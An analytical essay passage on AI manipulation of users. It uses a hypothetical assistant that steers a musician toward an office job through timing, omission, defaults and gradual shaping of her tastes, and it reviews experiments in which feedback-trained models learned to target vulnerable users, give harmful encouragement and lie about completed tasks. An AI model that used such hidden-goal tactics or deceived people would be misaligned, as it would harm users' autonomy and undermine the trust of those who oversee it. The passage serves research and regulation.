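Applied to these cases, the four accounts give roughly the following answers to whether the assistant is manipulating her.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Faulty mental state | Too little reflection | Indifference to reasons |
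|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the job | No | No | No | Only if it picks reasons purely for their effect |
| Lists the job first | Yes, if it relies on her not noticing | Only if she overrates the job as a result | Slightly | Yes, if it uses the order only because it works |
| Sends the acceptance unless she cancels | No, because it told her | No, if she understood | Somewhat | Yes, if it counts on her forgetting |
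| Leaves the tour off the list | Yes | Yes, if she thinks the list is complete | Yes | Yes |
| Waits until she is tired and anxious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapes her tastes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The midnight question is manipulative under all the accounts. Even if everything the assistant said about Lena's savings was true, it chose that moment because her fear would count for more than it should. The accounts differ only slightly on the shortened list. Lena already knows about her own band's tour, so leaving it out mainly makes it look like a less serious option. A user who had never heard of the tour would not know it was an option.

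They disagree about the acceptance letter, which resembles the pension defaults that Sunstein defends. The assistant hides nothing and causes no false belief, yet the letter may go out because Lena was busy. This seems manipulative if the assistant chose the method because it predicted that she would forget, but not if it chose the method because the offer was about to lapse. The letter would be the same in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from it which reason the assistant had.

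They also disagree about her tastes. If the podcasts gave Lena a false picture of office life, they would count as manipulative on Noggle's account. But if they were accurate and she came to enjoy office work, it is hard to say which of her mental states is faulty.

### Four tests

Since the accounts conflict, a developer might prefer tests that apply to a particular assistant. Would the influence still work if the assistant disclosed it? Would Lena endorse it? Does it work through her reasoning, so that it would fail if she had a good counterargument? Can she undo it?

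| What the assistant does | Works if disclosed? | Would she endorse it? | Works through her reasons? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until she signs |
| Lists the job first | Partly | She probably wouldn't mind | No | Easily |
| Sends the acceptance unless she cancels | Mostly | If she wanted a deadline | No | Until the letter goes |
| Leaves the tour off the list | No | No | No | Yes, if she thinks of the tour |
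| Waits until she is tired and anxious | Probably not | Not the next morning | No | Yes, if she has signed nothing |
| Shapes her tastes | Perhaps, once they have changed | Not beforehand, but yes afterward | No | Hardly |

Only the open argument passes all four. If the assistant says the offer will lapse and Lena replies that the firm has agreed to hold it for a year, that argument loses its force. But the acceptance letter goes out however good her reasons for touring are, unless she remembers to cancel it.

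The letter also shows a weakness in the disclosure test. Lena could know exactly how the default works and still forget about it. Some influences still work after they are disclosed because they are honest, and others because people can't resist them, like a slot machine with its odds printed on the front. So failing the disclosure test is good evidence of manipulation, but passing it is weak evidence that there was none.

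Whether Lena can undo a decision matters more for judging the stakes than for judging whether she was manipulated. The assistant could persuade her with an excellent argument, and by the time she regretted signing, the band might have left without her. If it frightened her at midnight instead, she could change her mind over breakfast. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) treats reversibility as one of several things that affect how bad an act of manipulation is, along with the person's vulnerability and any imbalance of power. On that view, reversibility doesn't determine whether the act was manipulation.

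Endorsement can conflict with the other tests too. Lena might know that she feels brave around other people and is honest with herself only late at night, and ask the assistant to bring up the job then. The question would still influence her through her fear, but she would have chosen that influence, much as people set limits on their own phones. Her request seems to be the main reason this wouldn't be manipulation, provided that she understood what she was asking for and can withdraw it.

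#### When the influence changes the judge

Shaping Lena's tastes defeats the endorsement test because it changes the person giving the endorsement. In January she might say she doesn't want to become someone who prefers an office, but by September she is that person and is glad of it. The assistant has produced the approval that was supposed to justify what it did. The same thing happens in the model of changing preferences, where Bob approves of conspiracy theories after they have changed his preferences.

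Asking her more often doesn't solve this. Suppose her wish to tour starts at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and she would accept any change of less than 0.05 from its current level. The assistant lowers it by 0.04 a month, asking her permission each time. She agrees every month, and after eight months it is at 0.28. She would have refused a drop of 0.32 at the start, but each monthly change was small enough for her to accept.

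The developer could count only what she says in January. That would protect her from this assistant, but it would also rule out many changes that people are later grateful for. A teenager who finds jazz boring may not want a teacher to make her love it, and she can't yet know what she would be missing. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want to behave in the future, such as how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and also asking whether they approve of a change after it has happened. If both answers had to be yes, the assistant couldn't succeed just by making people approve afterward, as long as it hadn't already influenced the first answer. But it could also never help people acquire tastes they would refuse in advance.

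The disclosure test works better if the assistant has to disclose its plan at the start. In January it would have to say, "I am going to play you fewer live recordings so that you come to want the job." Lena could then play more of them herself. The jazz teacher can pass this version, because a pupil may keep coming even though she knows the teacher hopes to change her taste. This version also explains part of what is wrong with the assistant's podcasts. Each would be harmless as a suggestion from a friend, but the assistant relied on Lena not knowing what they were for.

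If Lena never received such a disclosure, she will have trouble discovering the influence later, because her memories of what she used to enjoy may have shifted too. An auditor could compare users who had the assistant with similar users who didn't, and check whether the first group's tastes had moved toward what the assistant recommended. That would detect a shift across many people, but it couldn't show that Lena was one of those affected.

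### What experiments have found

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that training could produce manipulation. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from what they had told it about themselves. It encouraged those users and treated everyone else properly.

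Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own supposed benefit. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but it shows that a developer can't establish that an assistant is benevolent by reading its explanations. Removing the worst conversations from the training data had mixed results. When a booking tool kept failing, this stopped the model from lying that it had booked the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

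These users were simulated, and a wellbeing assistant would learn from how people's lives went rather than from a thumbs-up. But some people will say they feel better after almost any confident reassurance, and an assistant rewarded for such reports could learn to find those people in the same way.

Later experiments tested real people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three assistants. One aimed to benefit the user, another had a hidden objective, and the third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. The assistant with only a hidden objective could sway people's decisions as effectively as the one that also had the tactics.

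The largest of these studies is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The model's hidden goal was to move their opinion in a direction the researchers had assigned. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive anyone. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched.

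| Topic | Cards only | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet for policies and investments, the extra tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched. Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, and replies that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information with more. These correlations don't show cause, since the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

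So a developer can't assume that an assistant has little influence just because it rarely uses recognizable tactics. The switching also doesn't show that the assistant manipulated anyone, because people may have switched for good reasons, such as getting answers to questions they couldn't ask a card. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy."

Shen and colleagues come closest to testing benevolent manipulation. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. Some versions of the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on it, and others had a hidden aim meant to be good for people. Both kinds had instructions to use tactics such as flattery and guilt. A third kind had neither a hidden aim nor tactics. In a small sample that people rated by hand, conversations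 with good hidden aims were almost as easy to tell apart from the ordinary ones as conversations with harmful aims were. This supports the accounts on which a method can be manipulative even when its aim is good. It doesn't show how people would rate a good hidden aim pursued without the tactics.

Shen and colleagues also found that scores from several existing methods for detecting manipulation in the conversations almost never predicted how far a participant's beliefs had moved. The one exception was a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was, which correlated weakly with belief change (0.14).

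#### An experiment with disclosure

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) come close to running the disclosure test. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone toward risky investments. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labeled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could click to see the tactic and the aim behind it. Their beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points out of 100 toward the assistant's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points among people who saw no disclosures.

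Most of this influence therefore failed the disclosure test. The disclosures changed people's opinions of the assistant more than their plans to follow its advice. Participants who saw them still showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and questioned the assistant's motives in fewer than 5%. So Lena might realize that her assistant was steering her and still follow its advice.

But the notices also called the method manipulation and explained how it might hurt the user, so some participants may have been reacting to the warning. To test well-meant guidance, researchers could give an assistant a hidden aim that is good for people, then disclose it in neutral words, such as "this assistant mentions savings first because it expects you to be happier with more of them". If the assistant still influenced people who had read that description, its influence would look more like advice.

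Producing such labels is also difficult. Smith and colleagues instructed the assistant to write a plan for each reply and took their labels from those plans. Two of the researchers and a language model then tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and the model hardly agreed with them at all. Users of a commercial assistant would have to rely on the developer to describe the assistant's aims honestly.

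All of these experiments with people measured changes within a single session. None tested whether an assistant could shape someone's tastes over months, which is where the endorsement test works worst.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI that uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause, with the same harm requirement, bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

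Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms of manipulation. Process harm is damage to someone's ability to reason about a decision, and it occurs even if the decision turns out well. Outcome harm is any harm that follows from the decision. The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires outcome harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about the law in general, which treats manipulation as a legal wrong only if someone can prove a further harm.

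Most of the steering in Lena's case would therefore probably be legal, even where it counts as manipulative on all four accounts. If the assistant frightened her into the job at midnight and she rated her life 7 for years afterward, she would struggle to show significant harm. The Act doesn't list tiredness as a vulnerability, although being short of money might count as one. If she became seriously depressed at the firm, she might have a case, but she would have to show that the assistant's methods had led to her depression.

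The Act is also poorly suited to dealing with narrowing, because an assistant could steer thousands of people into lives that suited them slightly less well without significantly harming any of them. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The Act does mention harm to groups, but a country with fewer touring musicians is hard to describe as a group that has been harmed.

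A ban on the process itself would cover benevolent manipulation, but regulators would need a reliable way to recognize manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label manipulative replies, and it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. A broad ban might also prohibit supermarkets from putting fruit at eye level. Regulators could instead require developers to tell users which outcomes an assistant steers them toward and how. An inspector could compare that statement with what the developer had rewarded in training, without judging whether each conversation was manipulative.
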